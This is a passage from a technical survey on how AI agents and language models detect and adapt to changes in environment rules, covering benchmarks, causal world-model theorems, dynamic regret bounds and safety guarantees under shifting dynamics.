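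The protection against losses could block a correct revision after a structural break. If recordings from before the break remain among the tests, a correct new rule predicts them badly, and the loss may exceed the limit. Shindo and colleagues exempt verified repairs to mechanisms, which could solve this if the system recognises the edit as a repair.

In tests on three Atari-style games, the system reportedly achieved high scores and made usable predictions of the games' mechanics. The method requires saving a game and replaying it with different actions. A cart on a real floor can't return to exactly the same state, so the method would have to compare separate attempts and allow for noise.

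### AdaExploreBench: noticing a change unaided

EvoBelief's code checks every relevant outcome against the stored rules. A language model without such a system has to notice for itself that its knowledge is outdated. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tested this ability with 256 episodes in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

In one episode, the agent manages a production schedule. For each order, it sees eight measurements and chooses among four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another production line. A hidden rule uses three of the measurements to determine how strong the intervention should be. The agent knows that the rule is one of four types, including a weighted sum and a list of conditions that must all hold, but not which type applies or which measurements matter.

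Each episode has 12 batches of eight decisions. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see how well every action would do in each. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the hidden rule changes without notice. The change replaces one of the three relevant measurements with a new one and reverses the effect of one of the other two. In the scheduling example, a rising production rate favoured weaker interventions before the change and stronger ones after it.

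The agent keeps the results of its own test cases. For past decisions, it sees only the rewards, not the cases or its choices. It can therefore notice that its rewards have dropped, but it needs new tests to find out why.

The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for good but imperfect choices. Random choices score 0% on average and perfect choices score 100%. Change recognition compares the actual changes in the rule with those implied by the agent's descriptions of it before and after the switch. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained when the rule stayed the same, and when the agent could also see its past cases and choices.

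| Model | Calibrated accuracy (%) | Change recognition (%) | Distinct test cases | Gain without a change | Gain with past cases shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 88 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 99 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 113 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 42 | 13 | −4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 23 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | 13 | 2 | 16 |
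| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The paper reports average gains of 6.2 points without a change and 9.4 points with past cases shown, across six of the seven models given these extra tests. Including the seventh, Qwen 3.5 9B, makes the averages 5.3 and 10.3 points. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was not given these tests, so its score can't be used to tell how much the change itself lowered performance.

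The eight models also don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other Claude model, so a score of 67.3% is not an upper limit for agents in late 2026. The lowest scores in the table come from small models that could barely learn the original rule, so removing the change hardly helped them.

In the first batch after the rule changed, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points among the six models that had been doing better than chance. By the last two batches, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Yet GPT-6 Sol's overall accuracy was only about 1 point higher when the rule never changed, possibly because it also explored less in that case, using 57 distinct test cases instead of 99.

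More testing did not reliably help. When the researchers forced seven models to run tests before every batch, the average number of distinct test cases rose from 43 to 63, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest the agents chose uninformative tests, but did not measure test quality directly.

Agents can also fail to revise a rule when they have the right evidence, as GPT-6 Sol did in the scheduling episode. After the change, it ran two tests that differed only in whether production was speeding up or slowing down. The results favoured a stronger intervention when production was speeding up, the reverse of the old rule. Yet GPT-6 Sol chose the strongest action for an order on a line that was slowing down, where a mild one was best, and it still described the old effect at the end of the episode.

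Across all eight models, agents identified only 10.8% of such reversals, compared with 33.5% of changes to the set of measurements that mattered. The scoring explains part of this gap, because a reversal counts as identified only if the agent gives the correct direction both before and after the change. Still, in 36.3% of episodes, the agent's description of the rule was exactly the same before and after the change.

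Showing agents their past cases helped most models, but Qwen 3.8 27B did worse. It ran only 17 tests of its own, down from 42, and almost never repeated an earlier one after the rule changed. Repeating a test is useful because a different result under the same conditions is direct evidence of a new rule. Qwen may have relied on outdated cases instead.

### A grid world with many disturbances

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tested five language models in a gridworld that combined several kinds of change. The agent had to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It saw only nearby squares, sometimes incorrectly. Dangerous squares could spread, the reliability and cost of actions shifted every 25 steps, and the agent moved to another place every 50 steps. At step 100, its movements and sensors became less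 reliable or more expensive.

On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 50% of episodes, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in 48%, GPT-5 mini in 34% and Qwen3 in 2%. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro again did best, with 38%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes and has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so most differences between the leading models could be due to chance.

These scores provide little evidence about adaptation specifically. Successful episodes lasted 23 to 85 steps on average, depending on the model and grid (excluding Qwen3, which succeeded only once), so many probably ended before the change at step 100. The agents' instructions also included a warning that the environment could change, and the event log could include a notice when it did. An agent could therefore respond to a change without detecting it from its own observations.

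The researchers also varied one disturbance at a time. In some tests, moderate noise or frequent relocation appeared to improve the success rate. But each point on their graphs comes from only five episodes, so one lucky episode raises the rate by 20 percentage points. These results are too uncertain to show that disruption helps agents explore.

### When the layout changes but the rules don't

An agent that is too quick to abandon its rules also does badly. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep using a rule when only the appearance of a game changes. It contains 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work doesn't. Ten games repeat exactly, and the other ten change their characters, objects or layouts between episodes but keep their rules.

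In the main test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest peak scores of the 11 language models, at 80.1 and 76.2 out of 100. Neither was included in the separate comparison of changing and repeating layouts, which measured how many points an agent's score rose per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the layout stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points with the same layout and 3.5 with changing ones.

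In the game logs, agents differed in how they used past experience, which may explain this result. In a game about pleasing bosses, Claude Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 started testing from scratch with each new boss. Some agents remembered the position of a successful menu choice instead of the reason it had worked, and chose the same position after the menu changed. A rule that explicitly states when an action works would help here.

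Writing rules down too early can also be harmful. After one ingredient combination failed in a game about making gems, a system called EvoTest added an instruction to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. EvoBelief's confirmation requirement is meant to prevent this kind of overgeneralisation.

Keeping complete records of past games sometimes worked better than summarising them. With Kimi K3, complete records gave an average score of 48.0, compared with 40.4 for a method that writes short lessons after each game, but with Claude Opus 5 the two were almost equal, at 48.2 and 48.8. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the interactions that support it, as EvoBelief does. The games' rules never change, so the tests don't show how much old records would mislead an agent after a break.

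### What these tests leave out

Most of these tests give the same result whenever the agent repeats an action under the same conditions, but the cart's movement is noisy, so it is hard to tell when an observation contradicts a rule. Suppose the rule predicts that a push of 2 moves the cart 2 units, and any error above 1 unit counts as a contradiction. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a working motor produces such an error on about 5% of pushes. The second contradiction comes after about 44 pushes on average, so an agent that discards a rule after two contradictions would soon discard a correct one. If the gain has halved, the second contradiction comes after about four pushes. The agent therefore needs to consider how often contradictions occur, as the changepoint tests do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that EvoBelief would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts in such environments.

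The February gridworld and ScrambleToolBench both included random failures, but shifts could appear in the gridworld's log, and ScrambleToolBench marked failures with a timeout message. Neither shows how well an agent can tell noise from a changed rule without such clues.

Text also makes the right variables easy to find. In AdaExploreBench, each measurement has a name and a description, and in MiniGrid the agent reads the colour of each key. A robot has to extract such facts from images, and an extraction error can make a correct rule look wrong. As the soil-nutrient rule shows, a missing fact can have the same effect even in a text environment.

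The EvoBelief and AdaExploreBench tests each contain one abrupt change, so they don't cover gradual change or the return of an old rule. If the blue key started working again in episode 41, EvoBelief would probably have to gather new evidence for it, because it had stopped counting the old evidence. A system that stored old rules with the conditions under which each one held could recover faster.

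Mistakes in these tests lost the agents only time or points. EvoBelief spent 1,051 steps on experiments in 240 MiniGrid episodes, or about four per episode, and trying the wrong key did no lasting damage. A robot testing whether a bridge still holds its weight could fall and be unable to try again. For experiments that are expensive or impossible to undo, Wang and colleagues propose explicit risk limits or human approval.

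## What theory requires of an adaptive agent

Most of the agents described so far adapt by revising an explicit model, such as a neural network or a list of rules. An agent that maps observations straight to actions has no explicit model, and it may not need one to adapt well. Theorists have asked whether such an agent must still have learned the causal structure of its environment. They have also calculated how much reward any agent must lose while its environment keeps changing.

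### What a choice between two bets reveals

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that one can recover an approximate causal model from the choices of any agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes. A simple bet shows how the proof works.

Every morning, an agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the floor is slippery (Y = 1) and a safe option that pays 0.6. An experimenter wants to know how often the floor is slippery but can watch only the agent's choices. The experimenter tells the agent that someone will pour oil on the floor with probability q, which forces Y to 1, and will otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a slippery floor is then

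q + (1 − q) · P(Y = 1).

An optimal agent takes the bet once q + (1 − q) · P(Y = 1) exceeds 0.6. If the agent switches to the bet at q = 1/3, then 1/3 + 2/3 · P(Y = 1) = 0.6. This gives P(Y = 1) = 0.4, so the floor must be slippery 40% of the time when left alone.

The same method can recover arrows in the causal graph. Suppose a pipe leaks on half of all days, and the floor is slippery on 50% of days with a leak and 30% of days without one. The agent switches at q = 0.2 if the experimenter opens the pipe and at about 0.43 if the experimenter shuts it, which shows that leaks affect the floor. If slippery floors caused the leaks instead, because the cart skidded into the pipe, opening or shutting the pipe wouldn't change the floor, and the agent would switch at 1/3 in both cases. Someone who had only records of leaks and slippery floors couldn't tell which explanation was right.

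Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for some regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. An agent that ignores the pipe and always switches at 1/3 loses at most 0.067 per bet in these tests, so an agent that never loses more than 0.05 must respond to the pipe. If an agent sometimes loses 0.1, it may not be possible to tell from its choices whether the arrow exists.

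### The theorem and its limits

The general theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under every change in a large family. Each change replaces a variable's value according to a rule that uses only that value, for example by fixing it or flipping it. The family also includes every random mixture of such changes.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect any other variable that determines its reward.
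- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.

Under these assumptions, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of every variable that directly or indirectly influences the reward, including variables the agent can't observe. When regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows at most in proportion to regret, and with no regret the policies determine the exact model. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except finely tuned ones, such as those where a variable changes how widely the rewards vary but never their average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

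The theorem assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred. Its conclusion still applies to an agent that copes without being told, because such an agent could be given the information and ignore it. But the theorem doesn't cover how an agent detects a change or identifies its kind, which is much of what recovery involves.

The family also contains far more changes than any practical test could cover. Each yes-or-no variable has four possible rules (leave it, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1), so ten variables give about a million combinations before any mixing. Agents that cope with fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. The family leaves out changes that add a variable, such as the cart's new headwind.

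The second assumption excludes the cart, because its pushes change its position. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to decisions that affect the environment. Their algorithm, as described in a workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), requires that the agent be optimal and that the experimenter already know how the agent's decision affects the variables it influences directly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls a sprinkler. The algorithm could work out how likely rain is in each month, but the experimenter has to supply the rule by which rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. For the cart, that rule is the law of motion, so this version of the algorithm couldn't show that an agent had learned the gain b.

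### New goals instead of new conditions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in an environment whose dynamics never change. Suppose a door button works on 90% of presses. An experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals, either at most k successes in 50 presses or more than k. The agent should choose whichever is more likely. By raising k until the agent changes its choice, the experimenter can estimate how often the button works.

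The theorem's error bound is

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability of a transition, n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. Agents that pursue longer sequences must therefore have more accurate information about the dynamics. An agent that only cares about the result of its next action needs no such information, because it can choose optimally without revealing anything about the probabilities.

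*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. In the button example, the bound for an agent that randomises is about 0.085, so randomising doesn't remove the need to learn the dynamics. The result still assumes that the environment stays the same, so a cart agent could meet every condition while b = 1 and fail as soon as someone swapped the motor's wires.

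Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new conditions takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, the cart's loading arm swings in the same step as the cart moves, so the agent cannot tell from its records whether the cart moves the arm or the arm pulls the cart. Both explanations predict the same result for every push, so the agent can reach any goal without knowing which is right. But if someone clamps the arm, the cart should keep moving under the first explanation and stop under the second.

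### Having a model and using one

The theorems prove that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent consults a model when it chooses. In the slippery-floor example, an agent could store a table with the right switching point for every condition. The experimenter could recover the same causal model from this table as from an agent that reasons about pipes and floors. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't establish whether an agent plans with the model.

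To recover the causal model, the experimenter also has to supply the list of variables and the exact reward for every outcome, then query the agent under many conditions. The tests so far have been small. Richens and Everitt used simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, while Richens and colleagues used one with 20 states and five actions. In the larger test, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

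Another objection is that the 2024 theorem assumes nearly as much as it proves. Richens and colleagues themselves remark that assuming low regret under interventions amounts to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The theorem is still informative because it shows that an agent can't handle the whole family of changes without a causal model. But it gives no reason to expect that a particular training method will produce an agent that can handle them.

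### Planning without knowing what has changed

An agent with a causal model still has to find out which change has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a probability for every combination of state and possible change. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the cart's wires are swapped with probability p. Moving towards the target earns 1 and moving away earns −1, so a forward push is worth 1 − 2p on average, a backward push is worth 2p − 1, and waiting is worth 0. Each value is linear in p, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the same holds for plans of any fixed length, so standard planning algorithms for partially observable environments still apply.

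The computation can still be enormous. If any of ten mechanisms may have changed, the agent has to consider 1,024 possible combinations of changes, each together with every state. The agent also needs the original causal model and a set of candidate changes that includes the real one. The paper contains no experiments.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Even an agent that knows which changes are possible loses reward while it gathers evidence. Theorists measure this loss by dynamic regret, which compares the agent at every step with the best action at that step:

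dynamic regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t).

Here r*_t is the expected reward of the best action at step t, and r_t is the expected reward of the agent's action. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best single action for the whole period, which is a poor standard in a changing world. Suppose the correct push earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, and someone swaps the wires halfway through, reversing which push is correct. An agent that always pushes forward has no ordinary regret, but its dynamic regret is T/2, where T is the number of steps.

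The loss also depends on how much the environment changes. The variation budget B adds up the largest change in any action's expected reward from each step to the next:

B = Σ max over a of |r_{t+1}(a) − r_t(a)|.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 10 could mean ten abrupt breaks of the largest possible size or a million tiny changes. When actions also affect future states, the budget includes changes in the transition probabilities as well.

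### How often to start again

A simple way to handle change is to discard everything learned and start again every W steps. Under fixed dynamics, a good learning algorithm has a regret of about √W after W steps. Over T steps there are T/W restarts, so relearning adds about T/√W to the regret. Between restarts, old data can mislead the agent by as much as the environment has changed since the last restart. This adds at most about W times the change within each block, or W·B overall, where B is the total change over the T steps.

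With T = 1,000,000 and B = 10, ignoring constant factors, the costs are:

| Steps between restarts (W) | Relearning, T/√W | Drift, W·B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 | 41,600 |
| 2,150 | 21,600 | 21,500 | 43,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |

The two sources of regret are equal when W = (T/B)^(2/3), or about 2,150. Total regret is lowest at a W of about 1,360, but it is only about 6% lower there than at 2,150. With either choice of W, regret grows in proportion to B^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

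If the environment keeps changing at the same rate, B grows in proportion to T, and the agent's average loss per step does not shrink as it runs longer. At the rate in this example, the formula B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) gives a loss of about 0.02 per step.

No algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi proved this in 2014 for bandit problems, in which actions affect only the immediate reward. Suppose there are two actions, each giving a reward of 0 or 1, and time is divided into blocks of 2,150 steps. In each block, one action's average reward is higher by 0.0215, but the agent isn't told which. If the agent tries both actions equally often, the standard error of the difference between their average rewards is still about 0.0215 at the end of the block. The agent therefore spends much of every block on the wrong action, even if it knows when each block begins.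 There are about 465 blocks, so the changes add up to a budget of 10. Choosing the wrong action half the time loses about 10,800 in total reward, the same order of magnitude as the restart method's regret.

Abrupt breaks can cause much less regret. If ten large, evenly spaced breaks use up the whole budget and the agent restarts at each one, it faces 11 regimes of about 91,000 steps. Its regret is about 11 × √91,000, or 3,300. A detection delay of 100 steps at each break would add at most 1,000.

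### When the agent doesn't know the budget

The best W depends on B, which an agent rarely knows in advance. Setting W to 10,000 balances the losses when B = 1, but when B = 10 it leads to more than twice the total loss of the W that balances them for that B.

Wei and Luo's 2021 method, MASTER, achieves the best growth rate without knowing B or the number of breaks. It runs copies of a learning algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts when their rewards no longer fit a stable environment. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, and long runs can reveal small ones. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli later proved that, for practical values of T, MASTER's tests never detect a change, so it behaves much like an agent that restarts at random. Its guarantee is also of little practical use, because it exceeds the largest possible loss until T becomes unrealistically large.

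When actions affect future states, the agent has more to relearn. Mao and colleagues proved in 2021 that the unavoidable regret in this case also grows with the cube root of S·A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Their algorithm's regret is close to this lower bound.

Adapting to even a small change can also require a lot of computation. Papadimitriou and Peng proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that after a change to a single state-action pair, updating the value of every state can take almost as many operations as there are states in the worst case. For example, a blocked corridor can change the best route from every room in a building. Adding a new state-action pair is considerably easier.

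### Why the bounds don't carry over to large neural models

The regret bounds are too loose to be useful in most environments where agents use neural world models. Ignoring constants and episode length, a bound of (S·A·B)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) exceeds T whenever S·A·B is larger than T. With B = 10 and a million steps, this happens when there are more than 100,000 state-action pairs. The Chemical environment, with its millions of colour combinations, far exceeds this number, and there are 2^4096 possible black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels.

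The restart calculation also assumes that the agent can relearn fixed dynamics with regret of about √W. This is generally unproven for large neural networks, and resetting one would discard anything it had learned before deployment. However, the worst case allows every mechanism to change in an unhelpful way, so an agent may do much better if only a few mechanisms change or old regimes return.

The usual regret proofs for changing decision processes also assume that all losses are temporary, because the agent can get back to any useful state. This assumption fails when, for example, a cart falls down a staircase and can't get back up.

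### Safety guarantees for the old dynamics

A proof that a policy is safe applies only to the dynamics it assumes. Suppose the cart has a wall 7 units ahead and makes a single push of 5. With b = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, it hits the wall only if the noise exceeds 2 units, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. If a mechanic fits a stronger motor and b rises to 1.5, the same push hits the wall 84% of the time. A changepoint detector that needs several pushes would detect the change too late. If b falls to 0.5, the old calculation is also out of date, but the cart is even less likely to crash.

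Small modelling errors weaken a safety guarantee gradually. If each step's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most ε, the predicted probability of an accident within H steps can be off by up to about H·ε. With an ε of 0.0001, a guarantee that this probability is at most 1% over 100 steps weakens to 2%. With an ε of 0.05, the guarantee is useless because the true probability could be almost anything.

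One solution is to prove safety for a range of dynamics. To keep the cart's average movement to at most 5 units for any gain up to 1.5, the agent must limit its push to 3.3. The guarantee then still holds with the new motor, but with the original motor the cart moves only 3.3 units per push instead of 5. The guarantee also fails if the gain rises above 1.5.

Alternatively, the system can withdraw a guarantee when the evidence for it weakens. In the interview *#AAMAS2026 blue sky award winner* (Robohub, 2026), the computer scientist Florent Delgrange describes a delivery robot in a warehouse where a forklift starts using a shortcut that was rarely used during training. A separate program, the verifier, would check whether the robot's policy is safe in its world model and whether the model is accurate enough along the relevant routes. When the forklift appears, the verifier would withdraw the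 guarantee for that area and block risky policy updates. The robot would then collect new data there, and the guarantee would return only after the model had been recalibrated.

A low average prediction error isn't enough for the second check, because the average can hide a rare transition that leads to a collision. Collecting the missing data may be dangerous if the robot has to enter the forklift's path. A guarantee for each robot doesn't automatically give a guarantee for the whole fleet, and each robot that learns a new route changes the conditions for the others. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda. Parts of the system exist, but keeping them all accurate while the agent learns is an open problem.
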